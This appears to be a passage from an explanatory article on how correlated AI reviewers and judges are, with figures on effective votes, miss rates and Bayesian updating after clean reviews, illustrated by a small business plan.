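| Fresh session of the same model | The earlier conversation | Everything the model learned in training |
| Same model in a different role | Some of the tendency to look in the same places | The same gaps in knowledge |
| Another model from the same family | Details of one model's training | Shared data, training methods and style |
| A model from another company | That company's data and methods | Overlapping public data, and errors common to strong models |
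| Running tests or calculations | Reliance on a model's opinion of the result | Anything untested, and mistakes in the tests |
| New facts from outside | Reliance on the model's guess about those facts | Mistakes in interpreting them |

In the panel that Kohli studied, rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and increasing the randomness made almost no difference, leaving the nine judges worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94.

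A new role may help more when a reviewer has a lot of material to search, because it can direct the reviewer to parts it would otherwise skim. Kohli's judges had only two sentences to read. Song had three models audit two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and a designer. The same model's findings in different roles overlapped by 23% on average, and different models' findings in the same role overlapped by 15%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so the low overlap could partly reflect different false alarms. The owner of the bicycle-repair business could ask one fresh session to review the plan as a lender and another as an office manager at one of the three firms. The two reviews might raise different questions, but neither would show how many employees will pay for repairs.

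A different model may review some material better and some worse. Song found that fresh Claude sessions had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but a lower one on documents (24.5% against 42.1%). By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the false reports from other companies' models reflected the reviewer's own assumptions, and most of these claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the number of planted errors found only from 85 to 87.

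Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how independent they are. Judges also tend to favour other models from their own family, according to research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which is a reason to choose a judge from another family. But *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that the bias may persist even then, because training data overlap. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

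The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between leading models and much weaker open ones. But independence alone doesn't make a reviewer useful, since a coin toss is also independent of the other reviewers. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate than both, at 93.3%, although its effective number of votes was only 1.4.

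The result of running a program doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the code, as a review by any model does. But *Pramana* (2026) points out that unit tests, which check small parts of a program, miss bugs. If the model that misunderstood the request also writes the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding, and the faulty program will pass. The tests should therefore be based on the original request, not the finished code.

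A spreadsheet can check the arithmetic in the business plan's cash-flow forecast, but not whether the assumed take-up rate is right. A two-week trial at one of the firms would test that rate.

### What a correlated reviewer is still worth

A reviewer can catch mistakes without being independent. Song's second reviews found some planted errors that the first had missed, though they added many more false reports. If the owner can check an objection, it is as useful from a copy of the model as from an unrelated reviewer. For example, if a fresh session notices that the forecast counts one firm's employees twice, the owner can confirm the error even though the same model wrote the forecast.

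Correlation matters most when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the plan has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer misses such flaws 46.6% of the time, the miss rate in the repeated-review example. To keep the sum simple, suppose it never objects to a sound plan. After one review without objections, the chance of a flaw is

(0.20 × 0.466) / (0.20 × 0.466 + 0.80) = 10.4%

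A second clean review from an independent reviewer would lower this to 5.1%, but with the 38% joint miss rate from Song's reviews, it falls only to 8.7%. The second approval therefore adds much less evidence than it appears to, though the first is still useful.

Adding more judges doesn't make unanimous approval safe either. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.
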